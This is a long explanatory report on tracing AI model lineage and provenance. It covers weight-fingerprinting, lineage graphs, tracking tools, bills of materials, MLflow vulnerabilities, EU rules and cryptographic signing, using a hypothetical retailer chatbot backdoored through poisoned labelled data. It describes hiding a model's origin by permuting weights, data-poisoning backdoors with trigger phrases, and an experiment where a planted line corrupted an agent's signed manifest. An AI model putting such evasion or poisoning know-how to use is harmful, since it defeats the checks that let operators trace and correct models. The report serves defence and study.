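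so anyone who has samples of all three sets of weights can solve for α. In one test on a more complicated kind of merge, the tool's estimates were within 0.011 of the published proportions. It needs the right candidates, though, and a private parent would not be in its database. Close relatives are also hard to separate. A fine-tuned model may match versions 0.1 and 0.3 of Mistral-7B equally well, in which case the tool reports a tie.

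Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can rearrange its weights without changing what it does. For example, swapping two units in a layer along with all their connections leaves the outputs the same but moves many weights to new positions, which lowers the model's cosine similarity to the original. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) tested rewrites that preserve a model's function and found that other weight-based methods weakened or failed, while their own score did not change. Their score also correctly sorted ten public LLaMA-2 models into three related and seven unrelated ones. Bin Adil and Aamir warn, however, that attacks have defeated fingerprints researchers had believed robust.

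Investigators cannot detect distillation by comparing weights, because the smaller model need not share any with the larger one. Comparing behaviour can help. *TokenPrint* (2026) describes a fingerprint that works even for models with no weights in common, but recommends it for suggesting possible relationships to examine more closely.

### Could these methods replace records?

When weights are public, these methods can partly replace a record. More than 60% of the models on the Hugging Face Hub do not name a parent, according to a survey that Bin Adil and Aamir cite. A security team that relied on the hub's labels to find the derivatives of a flawed model would miss many that a weight comparison could find. Premise 3 is therefore too strong if it means that nobody can trace related models without a record. The methods also work when a developer has lied about a model's origin. But they cannot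 find a private derivative like the retailer's chatbot unless the retailer runs the comparison itself.

Knowing that two models are related is also less useful than knowing what somebody did to them. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) examines NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which NVIDIA built from Alibaba's Qwen. Qwen models appeared among their closest relatives 1.74 times as often as chance would predict when the researchers compared weights, and 1.89 times as often when they compared behaviour. The researchers stress that such similarity is evidence of a relationship but does not prove how anyone trained a model. It also doesn't show whether the descendant inherited a particular vulnerability. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot by itself show which model came first. Some academic methods infer the direction by analysing a whole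 population of models, but they handle undocumented merges poorly.

An alarm from an API monitor is even less specific. It can narrow the time of a change to within about a day, but new chips, a revised system prompt or a malicious fine-tune could all trigger it. It does not identify who made the change, and the monitor covers only the endpoint it queries. During the Grok incident of May 2025, a monitor on xAI's API would probably have detected nothing if the edited prompt applied only to the chatbot on X. A security team would still need the provider's records to find the cause, or would have to test the model for harmful behaviour, which is difficult for the same reasons as finding a backdoor.

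All of these methods also require something saved from before the change. A monitor needs earlier replies, an audit needs a genuine copy of the model, and an ancestry test needs the weights or fingerprints of possible parents. A customer who starts monitoring today cannot learn whether the model changed yesterday. If an API returns logprobs, the customer can collect a baseline without the provider's help, for about 14 cents a year.

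## Lineage graphs and version-tracking tools

Monitoring can show that a chatbot has changed, and comparing weights can identify related models, but a security team also needs to know what somebody did to the chatbot. For that, the team needs its lineage, a record of the artifacts and steps that produced the chatbot and of what people later made from it. Lineage is easiest to search when stored as a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges).

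### Entities, activities and agents

The standard vocabulary for these graphs comes from W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013). W3C, the World Wide Web Consortium, sets technical standards for the web, but it designed this one for anything with a history, including paintings and second-hand cars. There are three types of node:

- an entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a dataset or a model file;
- an activity takes place over a period of time and uses, changes or produces entities, as a training run does;
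- an agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and may be a person, an organisation or a program.

Two types of edge matter most for lineage. *Used* leads from an activity to an entity it took as input, and *was generated by* leads from an entity to the activity that produced it. Suppose the retailer pays a contractor to mark the good answers in its old support conversations. The labelling is an activity that used the conversations and generated a dataset, and the contractor is an agent who acted on the retailer's behalf. Adding agents, times and places to lineage turns it into provenance.

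Because an entity has "fixed aspects" by definition, changing one of them creates a new entity. In one of W3C's examples, a car in Boston and the same car after a drive to Cambridge are two entities. Likewise, if an engineer edits the retailer's prompt, the old and new prompts are two entities, even though the file name is the same. A tool with a single node for "prompt.txt" cannot represent the edit.

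PROV also has an edge for derivation, which means that one entity influenced another. Derivation can't be inferred from the other edges. For example, a painter may mix some paint and never apply it to the canvas, and W3C would not normally consider the painting to derive from that paint. A graph with only *used* and *was generated by* edges therefore shows only possible influences.

Medical researchers already apply this vocabulary to models. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies, one of which describes a tool called AI Model Passport. An auditor can search the tool's graph to find out where a dataset came from, how staff anonymised it and who approved the model.

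### Two queries on the retailer's graph

The retailer's lineage graph might contain five activities and nine entities. Model 1 and Model 2 are successive versions of the support chatbot, and the merged model combines Model 1 with another firm's model that writes better Dutch.

| Activity | Used | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Old conversations | Dataset 1 |
| Fine-tuning 1 | Base model, Dataset 1 | Model 1 |
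| Serving | Model 1, Prompt 1 | Chat logs |
| Fine-tuning 2 | Base model, chat logs | Model 2 |
| Merging | Model 1, Dutch model | Merged model |

PROV's edges point back in time, from a result to what it depended on. One can therefore define

ancestors(x) = all nodes y such that a path of edges leads from x to y

descendants(x) = all nodes y such that a path of edges leads from y to x

Suppose Model 2 approves any refund for a customer who types a particular odd phrase. To list the possible causes, the security team looks up the ancestors of Model 2. Fine-tuning 2 used the base model and the chat logs. Serving used Model 1 and Prompt 1 to generate the chat logs. Fine-tuning 1 produced Model 1 using Dataset 1, which came from the old conversations. The team now has six suspect artifacts and four suspect activities, and it can leave out the Dutch model.

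The graph helps the team plan its tests, though it doesn't identify the source of the fault. If Model 1 also responds to the odd phrase and the base model does not, the fault probably entered with Dataset 1 or the steps around it.

The second query runs forward. Suppose the contractor admits to planting the phrase in Dataset 1. The descendants of Dataset 1 include Model 1, the chat logs, Model 2 and the merged model. The team has three models to check, and it should stop training on the chat logs until it has examined them.

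The edge from the chat logs to the serving step could easily go unrecorded, for example if an engineer exported the logs to a shared folder and someone else later imported them as a new dataset. The forward query from Dataset 1 would then return only Model 1 and the merged model, and the team might leave Model 2 running with the backdoor.

Nothing in this shorter answer indicates that it is incomplete. The chat logs now have no recorded origin, but neither do the old conversations, which human staff and customers wrote before the graph begins. The backward query from Model 2 is also wrong, because it stops at the base model and the chat logs without reaching Dataset 1.

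The retailer could catch some of these omissions by requiring every artifact to have either a generating activity or a note that it came from outside the pipeline. Software could then flag the chat logs, which had neither. This rule would fail if the person who imported the logs marked them as outside data.

### What common tools record

Git, the version-control system most programmers use, handles very large files badly. DVC (Data Version Control) keeps them outside Git in content-addressed storage, where a file's address is its digest. When an engineer adds a dataset, DVC computes the digest, copies the file into the store under that digest, and writes the digest to a small text file. The engineer commits only the text file to Git, which records the date, the author's name and a comment. If someone later changes one conversation in the dataset, the digest changes, so DVC stores the new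 version alongside the old one. To recover the dataset behind last March's chatbot, the engineer goes back to the March commit and has DVC fetch the file with the digest listed there.

DVC can also record steps. The engineer lists each step's command, inputs and outputs, and after running the step, DVC writes the digests of the inputs and outputs to another small file. The inputs correspond to PROV's *used* edges and the outputs to its *was generated by* edges. By default, DVC computes the digests with MD5, an old hash function for which cryptographers can construct two different files with the same digest. MD5 is good enough to detect accidental changes, but an attacker who prepared a harmless file and a harmful one together could later swap them without changing the digest.

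MLflow, another widely used tool, organises its records by run, which usually means one execution of a training script. The script calls MLflow to log its settings, its results and any files it produces. *How are MLOps Frameworks Used in Open Source Projects?* (Zampetti, Stocchetti and colleagues, 2026) includes a short example script that logs a learning rate of 0.1 and five steadily falling error values. The script doesn't train a model; the programmer typed in the numbers, and MLflow would display them just like real results. MLflow can also log settings automatically for common training libraries, which makes honest mistakes less likely.

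MLflow's registry gives each trained model a version number, links it to the run that produced it, and lets engineers mark which version is in production. JFrog's *From MLOps to MLOops* (2024) calls such a registry the "single source of truth" for an organisation's models. That is a reasonable goal, but the registry is only as reliable as the run logs it depends on.

Weights & Biases, a commercial service, also logs runs, but its artifact feature comes closest to PROV. A script declares each input with one command and saves each output with another, and the service draws the resulting graph. It creates a new version of an artifact only if the contents have changed, and a label such as "latest" moves to the newest version. A script that loads "latest" may therefore use different data each month, but the record of each run identifies the exact version used.

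All three tools depend on somebody to declare the inputs. If the retailer's training script also reads an undeclared file of extra examples from an engineer's laptop, the graph will have no edge for that file.

### Why a list of contents is not a history

These tools mostly keep their records inside the firm and in their own formats. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) lists the models, datasets and software in a system in a standard format, such as CycloneDX. A supplier can send it with the model, and the customer's software can read it. The AIBOM extends the software bill of materials, which firms use to check whether a product contains a component with a known flaw.

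An AIBOM for Model 2 would list the base model, the chat logs and the software libraries. The list alone would not show that Model 1 had written half of each conversation. CycloneDX has optional fields for a component's ancestors and for the steps that made it, so an AIBOM can include some history if its author fills them in. But each AIBOM describes a single release, so the retailer would need two to find out what changed between releases. Neither would show a change that someone made and then reversed between the two releases.

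Public information about a model is often too sparse even for a good AI bill of materials (AIBOM), a list of the model's contents. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, generated AIBOMs for 97,940 models that had each been downloaded more than 100 times. They used a free program that reads a model's public page and files, made by the software-security nonprofit OWASP. Only 39% of the AIBOMs named a dataset, and 25% gave any training settings. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

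The OWASP program also gives each AIBOM a completeness score out of 100:

score = P × Σ wᵢ × (fields present in category i / fields in category i)

The weights wᵢ of the five categories add up to 100, and P reduces the score if important fields are missing. The average score of 54.3 overstates how well the models are documented. The program can fill in basics such as a model's name, type and download location for every repository, so even the worst-documented model scored 46.6.

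The program may also have caused some of the gaps. The fields for intended use and training information were empty in all 97,940 AIBOMs. Publishers commonly describe intended uses on their model pages, which suggests that the program failed to extract these descriptions. The figure for datasets is more informative because the program clearly can read that field.

*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) examined the metadata of 317,133 language models on the Hugging Face Hub. More than half of the entries for licence and for method of derivation, such as fine-tuning or merging, were blank. The researchers trained classifiers to predict the missing values from a model's tags and the names of the settings in its configuration file. A quantized model, for example, tends to have settings that its parent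 lacks. With the predictions filled in, the number of derivation chains they could trace rose from 31,795 to 131,788. The increase is a good indication of how much is missing, but a prediction would be weak evidence about the origin of any one model.

### Where the records run out

Zampetti and colleagues also studied how 969 open-source projects used MLflow, Weights & Biases or one of six similar tracking tools. Only 24 projects ran the tool in an automated GitHub workflow. Some of the others may have automated their work elsewhere, but where an engineer starts each step by hand, the record depends on what that engineer remembers to do.

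Most of the tools cover just part of a pipeline, but only 29 projects combined two or more of them. A review by Nirujan and colleagues also found that data systems, training tools and serving software often monitor separate parts of the pipeline, so staff struggle to tell where a fault began. Each tool also has its own identifiers, so the same model may have a run number in MLflow, a version number in the registry and a digest in the container that serves it. An engineer can match copies by digest if the file is unchanged, but quantization changes the file, so matching them then requires an explicit record or a comparison of weights.

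Human labelling seldom appears in the records. Around a hundred of the projects defined a pipeline with a workflow tool, and only two of those pipelines included a labelling step. If the retailer's pipeline also left out labelling, its graph would begin at Dataset 1 and omit the contractor who planted the phrase. Nirujan and colleagues describe an exception, LIFEDATA, which uses Git and DVC to record labelling activities and information about the people who did them.

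Merged models are easy to represent in PROV because the merging step has two *used* edges, but it is hard to get people to supply them. Bin Adil and Aamir point out that nobody verifies the parents that uploaders declare on Hugging Face, and that the company once organised volunteers to fill in missing entries by hand. Even a correct entry may give only the parents' names, while reproducing a merge also requires the method and the proportions.

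Records also tend to stop before a chatbot starts running. Of the 400 projects that used MLflow, 189 logged training with it but only 5 used it for deployment. Many of these projects may be research code that never serves a customer, so the figures probably overstate the gap in companies. But the Grok and Claude incidents both began with changes to prompts or serving software, which a training log would not include. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) proposes extending lineage past deployment to each decision a system makes, the action it takes and the effect. For the retailer, this would mean connecting a refund to the conversation that led to it.

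Many of these logs are easy to edit. In the example by Zampetti and colleagues, MLflow writes to a folder on the programmer's computer, where anyone with access can later change a recorded learning rate. Someone with enough permissions can also rewrite a Git history. Signatures and tamper-evident logs help detect such edits, but they cannot fill in links that nobody recorded in the lineage graph.

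Premise 4, that records are often missing or untrustworthy, therefore holds for public models and probably for open-source projects. None of these studies audited a company's internal records.

### Which examples the model learned from

Even a complete version of the retailer's graph would lead only to Dataset 1 as a whole, which contains a few thousand examples. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) describes FG-Trac, a tool that keeps a record for every example. It is designed to log whether each example was used for training or testing, when the program processed it, and which version of the model was involved.

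At selected checkpoints, FG-Trac also estimates how training on one example s affects the model's answer to another example t:

I(s → t) = Σ ∇ℓ(θ_c, t) · ∇ℓ(θ_c, s)

The sum runs over the checkpoints c, and θ_c is the model's weights at each one. ℓ measures the model's error on an example, and its gradient ∇ℓ lists how that error would change with each weight. If the gradients for s and t point in similar directions, a training step that reduces the error on s also reduces the error on t, and the score is positive. In a test on 60,000 small pictures, one photograph of a deer scored between 8.85 and 12.14 for its influence on pictures of other deer, and about −1.6 for its influence on pictures of frogs, cats and horses.

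A security team could use these scores to search a poisoned dataset. It would set t to a conversation in which the chatbot wrongly approved a refund, then rank the training examples by their influence on t. If the attack worked in the usual way, the contractor's examples should come near the top. Chen and colleagues did not test the method on language models or poisoned data. Their experiments used a small image classifier and a model for brain scans. The method may also be less useful when bad behaviour comes from the combined effect of thousands of examples, as it may have in the model that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code.

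Recording which examples a model used takes little time or storage. On the 60,000 pictures, FG-Trac lengthened each pass through the data by less than 2%, and the logs for 100 passes took up about 1.2 gigabytes, or roughly 200 bytes per picture per pass. The largest model in the poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues trained on 260 billion tokens. If a document averages 1,000 tokens and each record is the same size, a log of one pass would take up about 52 gigabytes, a small fraction of the size of the text.

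Estimating influence takes much more computation and storage than logging examples. A gradient contains one number for every weight, so a single example's gradient can take up as much space as the model. FG-Trac made each pass take 2.5 times as long on one set of brain scans and 2.9 times as long on another, although the original passes took only about half a second or less. A firm could reasonably log every example and calculate influence only during an investigation, if it had kept the checkpoints and the data.

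FG-Trac makes later changes to its logs detectable, but it does not protect against an operator who bypasses the logging. An insider could switch the logging off, train the model on a few hundred poisoned examples and switch it back on.

### Flaws in the tracking servers

An attacker who breaks into a tracking server may be able to change both a model and the record of where it came from. OSV's *CVE-2026-2651* (2026) describes such a weakness in MLflow, rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity. In one common configuration, the server did not check permissions on files that users uploaded in several parts, so an attacker with an ordinary account could overwrite other people's artifacts. The attacker could replace a model this way while leaving the original training details in the run log.

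A digest stored separately would expose the substitution. With DVC, for example, every engineer who has cloned the Git repository also has the list of digests, so an attacker who controls only the file store cannot alter every copy of the list. It is hard to tell which MLflow versions are safe, because the vulnerability entry gives 3.10.0 as the fixed version but also lists 3.10.1 as affected.

Attackers are already exploiting a different MLflow flaw. CrowdSec's *MLflow Authentication Bypass (CVE-2026-2652)* (2026) reports that the server required a password for its web pages but not for some other routes, including one that accepts traces, the records of what an AI application did. An outsider could insert fabricated traces into a team's experiments. If the retailer uses traces to decide whether a new chatbot is safe to release, false ones could lead it to the wrong decision. OSV's *CVE-2026-2652*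 (2026) lists versions 3.9.0 and earlier as affected.

CrowdSec, which sells protection against cyberattacks, recorded 352 attempted attacks on tracking servers from 129 internet addresses, beginning on 20 July. It classified 79% as attempts to take over the machine, 17% as preparation for ransomware and 5% as data theft. Tracking servers are attractive targets because they hold passwords that give access to storage and computing power. The data show that attackers try to break into these servers, but not that any of them wanted to falsify a model's history.

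Two other MLflow flaws became public in February 2026. Zero Day Initiative's *MLflow Tracking Server Artifact Handler Directory Traversal Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes one that let outsiders run code on the server without logging in. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2635* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, concerns the other, default passwords built into the software. MLflow is not unusual in having such flaws. In 2024 JFrog studied six popular platforms for building and running models and reported more than 20 vulnerabilities. By default, three of the platforms let anyone on the same network run code.

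### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act makes some records compulsory for high-risk systems, such as AI that selects job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness. Under Article 11 and Annex IV, the provider must write technical documentation before putting the system on the market and keep it up to date. The documentation must cover the origin of the training data, how people labelled it, and relevant changes to the system over its lifecycle. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically while it operates. Providers must keep the documentation for ten years. Both they and the organisations that use the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

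The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Parliament and Council agreed on in 2026, moves the date to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

Since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties, including documenting how they trained and tested their models. Those whose models were already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Developers who release models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this documentation unless the models are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, but they must still publish a summary of the training content.

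The retailer might therefore benefit very little from these rules. Its refund chatbot would probably not count as high-risk, and the developer of its base model may be exempt from the documentation duty. The Act also requires a description of relevant changes, but a provider could write this from memory months later. It does not require digests or a complete log of changes, so a firm could comply and still be unable to answer the two queries.

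### Whether the records are worth keeping

Critics can argue that extensive logging is expensive and that nobody reads the results. For a firm like the retailer, computing and storage are a minor part of the cost. If it saved a new 4-gigabyte model every week, it would have about 208 gigabytes after a year, which would cost a few dollars a month to store at typical cloud prices. The developer of a large base model would have far more to keep, including raw web data.

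Engineers' time is probably the greater obstacle. In the study by Zampetti and colleagues, 447 projects used Weights & Biases and 400 used MLflow, both of which take only a few lines to add to a script. Only 79 projects used Prefect, 18 used Metaflow and 15 used Kedro, all of which require programmers to reorganise their code into defined steps. These three tools make the structure of a pipeline explicit, so the records that are easiest to collect are often not the ones needed to trace lineage.

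There is also good evidence that people neglect the output of monitoring tools. Nirujan and colleagues report that badly calibrated monitors raise so many alarms that staff ignore them or switch them off, and that documents written after development soon stop matching the system. But while an alarm is useless unless someone responds to it promptly, a team can leave a lineage record unread for two years and still use it to find every descendant of a bad dataset.

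Nobody notices when unread records are incomplete. The missing edge between the chat logs and the serving step would do no harm until the retailer had to trace a poisoned dataset, and by then the engineer who exported the logs might have left. The retailer could guard against this by asking an engineer each month to find one running model's exact base model, training data and prompt from the records alone. If the engineer gets stuck, the people who did the work probably still remember what is missing.

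## Signed records and what they prove

A lineage record is little help to an investigator who cannot tell whether someone has rewritten it. Cryptography can make edits to an MLflow log or a Git history detectable, though it cannot stop someone with the right permissions from making them. The usual method is to reduce a set of files to one short digest, sign the digest, and enter the signature in a public log.

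### From four files to one signature

Suppose the retailer packages its chatbot as four files: the weights, the tokenizer, the chat template and the decoding settings. A program first computes a digest of each file, h₁ to h₄. It can then write a manifest, which is a list of the file names with their digests, and compute a digest of that list. Or it can build a Merkle tree, which combines the digests in pairs until one is left:

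h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂)

h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)

root = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two digests end to end. If an attacker then adds a hidden instruction to the chat template, the digests change as follows:

| Digest | Covers | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | Weights | Same |
| h₂ | Tokenizer | Same |
| h₃ | Chat template | Different |
| h₄ | Decoding settings | Same |
| h₁₂ | Weights and tokenizer | Same |
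| h₃₄ | Template and settings | Different |
| root | All four files | Different |

With a manifest, h₃ and the digest of the whole list would change. For four files a tree has no real advantage over a list, but it helps with large collections. To show that a template belongs under a given root, the retailer needs to supply only h₄ and h₁₂, and anyone who has the template can compute the rest. Proving that one item is in a collection of n takes about log₂ n extra digests, or 20 for a million training documents. At 32 bytes each, that is 640 bytes, compared with 32 megabytes for the full list.

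An attacker who can replace a file on a website can often replace the digest published next to it. *Caleta* (2026), which describes a tool for running language models locally, points out that comparing digests is only as secure as the way the user obtained the expected digest. The retailer therefore signs the manifest or the root with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the attacker cannot produce a valid one for the altered template.

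A signature protects only the files the manifest lists. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), publishers commonly sign the weights or a container image and leave out templates and other small files, which people often edit later. The paper's attack exploits this gap. It fails if the publisher signs the whole bundle and the user checks the bundle before running the model.

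### Statements and public logs

A signed manifest contains no information about how anyone made the files. For that, the signer needs an attestation, a signed statement about an artifact. Most tools use the format of in-toto, a framework for describing the steps of a software supply chain. An in-toto statement has three main parts:

- the subject, which identifies one or more artifacts by digest;
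- the predicate type, which indicates what kind of claim follows;
- the predicate, which contains the claim.

For the retailer's Model 2, the subject would be the model's digest. The predicate type might be "training record", and the predicate would give the digests of the base model and the chat logs, the version of the training script, and the times training began and ended. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that an envelope holds the statement and its signature in one file, and that an outer bundle adds what a stranger needs to check them, such as a certificate.

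The retailer could still delete an embarrassing statement or sign a replacement with a false date. A transparency log makes both harder. It is a Merkle tree whose leaves are signed statements, or their digests, in order of arrival, and its operator regularly publishes the root. The operator can prove that an entry is in the tree and that today's tree extends yesterday's. If someone alters or removes an old entry, the second proof fails for anyone who kept yesterday's root. The log therefore works only if someone other than the operator keeps old roots and compares them.

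Microsoft researchers combined most of these parts for machine learning in 2021. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, by Stokes, England and Kane, describes VAMP, which they adapted from a system for authenticating news photographs and videos. Each dataset, program or model has a signed manifest. A fine-tuned model's manifest can also point to the manifests of its base model and training data, so the manifests form a signed lineage graph. A ledger records the order of publication, which signatures alone can't do reliably because a signer can set their computer's clock to any date. The researchers built VAMP as a web service but reported no tests of it on machine-learning attacks.

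The C2PA standard, best known for labelling the origin of images, still uses their approach. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* advises developers to list the base model and the fine-tuning data as "ingredients" of a fine-tuned model, and to do the same for each training checkpoint they release.

### What SLSA, Sigstore and OpenSSF Model Signing add

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies what a predicate about a software build should contain. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists these contents as the build service's identity, the instructions and parameters it received, its environment variables, and the digests of all its inputs. An investigator can compare these with what the project's build was supposed to use.

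Sigstore makes signing easier by removing the need to guard a private key for years. The signer logs in with an existing account, such as one on GitHub, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties a temporary key to that account. The signer's software then signs the artifact, and Sigstore's public log records the event. If an automated job signs the artifact, the certificate identifies the repository, the workflow file and the branch or tag (Santos-Grueiro, 2026, *A Difference Without a Distinction*). PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* recommends that signers watch the log for unexpected uses of their identity.

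Sigstore does not specify whose signature a user should expect. A stranger who takes over an abandoned model name on the Hugging Face Hub can sign the replacement files with their own account, and the signature will be valid. To catch this, the user has to specify the original publisher's identity when checking the signature. The log also does not record how a file reached the user. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) observes that a signed file uploaded to two registries has identical signatures in both.

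OpenSSF Model Signing adapts these methods to models, which often consist of many large files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a single signature over a manifest that can include weights, configuration, tokenizer and datasets. The signature is in a separate file, so publishers do not have to repackage the model. They can sign through Sigstore or with their own company's keys. The format reserves space for details such as training data and hardware, but at launch Maruseac and colleagues described support for these as future work. A basic model signature therefore links a set of files to a signer, but recording the training history requires separate attestations.

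### Checking at loading and before release

A user who checks a signature at download may run the model months later, after someone has altered the copy on disk. Checking the signature before every use would detect the change, but hashing a large model takes time. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report that hashing GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion weights, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. Their system hashes the weights on the graphics processor (GPU) that will run the model, once they are in its memory. It splits the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes many blocks at once and combines the results in a Merkle tree.

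The fastest version of Sentry was 11 to 269 times faster than the ordinary processor, depending on the model and the hash function, with the highest figure for SHA3. The speedup was smaller for SHA-256, which model-signing tools commonly use, because modern processors have special instructions for it. It ranged from 1.1 to 30 times across all versions of Sentry. The comparison somewhat favours Sentry, since the ordinary processor hashed each model as one continuous stream instead of dividing up the work.

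Training data needs a different method because training programs shuffle it and often mix several sources. Sentry uses a lattice hash, which adds up the digests of the individual examples:

D = Σ h(xᵢ) mod q

Each h(xᵢ) is a list of numbers, and the program adds the lists position by position, keeping only the remainder after division by q. Addition gives the same total in any order, so shuffling the examples does not change the digest. Someone who removes an example x from the dataset can update the digest by subtracting h(x). With the GPU, checking a set of 50,000 small pictures took 13% of the time needed to load and prepare the data, compared with 41% without it.

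Sentry can compare the total with the signed digest only after it has read every example. By then the model has trained on the whole dataset once, so an operator who discovers tampering has to discard that training. Gan and Ghodsi also assume that the people who sign and check artifacts have secure machines, so the system does not protect against data that was poisoned before its provider signed it.

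*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that every model must pass before it enters a trusted environment for training, fine-tuning or deployment. The supplier would attach claims about the model's training (data, code, software environment, settings, hardware and run times) and its release (such as the file format, scan results and the permissions the model needs). The gate checks the signatures, scans the files and then allows, quarantines or blocks the model. In one hypothetical case, a team downloads a model that has no signing identity and is in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines the model and reports what is missing.

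Unlike Sentry, this gate has no measured results. Tan and colleagues call their work a position paper and outline how they would test the gate's coverage, speed and false alarms. They do not expect most models to have trustworthy provenance, so a gate that blocked everything unsigned would probably stop most public models. They also concede that subtle backdoors may get through the gate.

### How many models are signed

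No recent count of signed public models seems to exist. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) measured signing on Hugging Face and three registries for software packages and container images, but it predates version 1.0 of the main model-signing tool, which Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced in April 2025.

Some large publishers now routinely sign their models. NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them in NGC, its own catalogue. OpenSSF describes a Google project in which a model hub checks signatures automatically and displays the result. These cases show that signing can work at scale when the platform does it for the publisher, but they provide little evidence about the millions of models that individuals upload.

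As a rough comparison from ordinary software, Santos-Grueiro found that 43% of sampled packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry, and 40% on PyPI, the main Python registry, had signed provenance for at least one release. The samples included only packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years, so the share across all packages is probably lower.

### Five claims that are easy to confuse

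A hub that displays the word "signed" next to a model may lead a user to believe more than the signature can support. At least five different claims are involved:

| Claim | Does a valid signature establish it? |
|---|---|
| The file is intact | Yes, but only since the moment of signing |
| This party signed it | Someone used that party's key or account |
| These steps produced it | No; an attestation establishes only that the signer made this statement |
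| The steps were authorized | No |
| The result is safe | No |

The second claim is weaker than it sounds because signers may be vouching for other people's work. For example, the quantized files that people run at home often come from volunteers rather than the model's developer. Liu and Tsai (2026) note in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest volunteer can put a valid signature on a backdoored file.

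For the third claim, a user has to trust whoever wrote the statement or find a way to check it against what was done. A signature does not show that the signer's claims are true or complete, as Kainan and Hershman (2026) acknowledge about their own signed records in *Agentic process evidence*.

A test of pnpm, a program that installs JavaScript packages, shows how hard it is to infer the fourth claim from a record. pnpm has an optional rule that refuses any release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier release of the same package. This should catch an attacker who has stolen a maintainer's password and uploads a package by hand. When Santos-Grueiro tried the rule on the 1,000 most popular packages, it blocked 16, 14 of them because of a single genuine security fix that the maintainers had published by hand. The rule also flagged 17 malicious releases in reconstructed attacks, but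 the attackers had enough access to get 15 of them past the rule by adding the missing evidence.

A firm can instead record approvals explicitly. Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, proposes that each source of evidence should count only for the kinds of claim it is competent to support:

trusted claims = (claims the evidence makes) ∩ (claims its source may establish)

Under Koch's design, a testing program could establish that a model passed its tests but not that a manager had approved it. Koch would also tie each approval to an exact digest and set of rules, because an approval of last week's model should not cover this week's. This is a design, and he does not claim it works better in practice than existing tools.

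An experiment in *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) illustrates the gap between the first claim and the fifth. One AI agent extracted a task's requirements into a manifest, which was signed and handed to other agents. The researchers planted a misleading line in the input before the signing step. With OpenAI's model gpt-oss-20b, the share of runs that ended in an unsafe change rose from 11.1% to 63.9%, and in every unsafe run the manifest had been corrupted before it was signed. The signature then protected the corrupted version from correction. The paper concludes that someone must check the contents before signing.

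### Compromised build systems and insiders

According to Google (2025), signing a model during training and checking it at every later step would prevent most tampering, provided nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. An attacker who controls the retailer's training server could train the model on 250 extra documents and sign a statement that lists only the approved dataset, and all the digests and signatures would still be valid.

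A similar attack hit ordinary software in May 2026. SLSA (2026) describes how attackers got malicious code into the automated release job of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. The code read a login token from the job's memory and used it to sign and publish 84 malicious packages, bypassing the job's rules on when to publish. The attestations pointed to the correct repository and workflow, but SLSA states that valid provenance did not protect users.

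The retailer could reduce this risk by keeping the signing key on a separate machine that the training job cannot control. But if the training server supplies the list of datasets, the other machine may sign a false list. Detecting this requires a second source of evidence, such as an independent rerun of the step or a report from trusted hardware showing which program ran. The log is still useful after an attack is discovered, because the security team can look up everything signed with the stolen identity and withdraw it.

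In June 2026, attackers used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to add malicious code to several of the company's repositories without review. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that the attackers compromised at least 32 packages, which together had about 80,000 downloads a week. The company's normal pipeline built these packages, so the provenance was accurate. The first three claims in the table were true, and the fourth was false.

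Even the fourth claim can be true when an authorized insider makes the change. Gan and Ghodsi cite an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, who sabotaged the company's models. They argue that firms should therefore check models regularly, ideally before every use. Such checks would help if an insider altered a model after a colleague had signed it, but not if the insider had permission to make the change and sign the result, like the contractor who planted the odd phrase in the retailer's Dataset 1.

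A firm can require a second person to approve each change. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* describes two-party review as part of the highest level of SLSA. The reviewer would still have to recognise the harmful change, and few people would notice an odd phrase among several thousand support conversations. The signed record is more useful after the change, when it can show which account made it and which earlier version did not contain it. This may also deter insiders who know about the record.

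### Changes written by AI agents

A Git commit records an author, but an AI agent may have written the change. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, which engineers then approved. Kainan and Hershman, who work at JFrog, argue that the usual controls rest on the assumption that colleagues can question the author later. An agent's session ends, and the commit does not show which model wrote the code, what instructions it had read or whether a person had checked the result.

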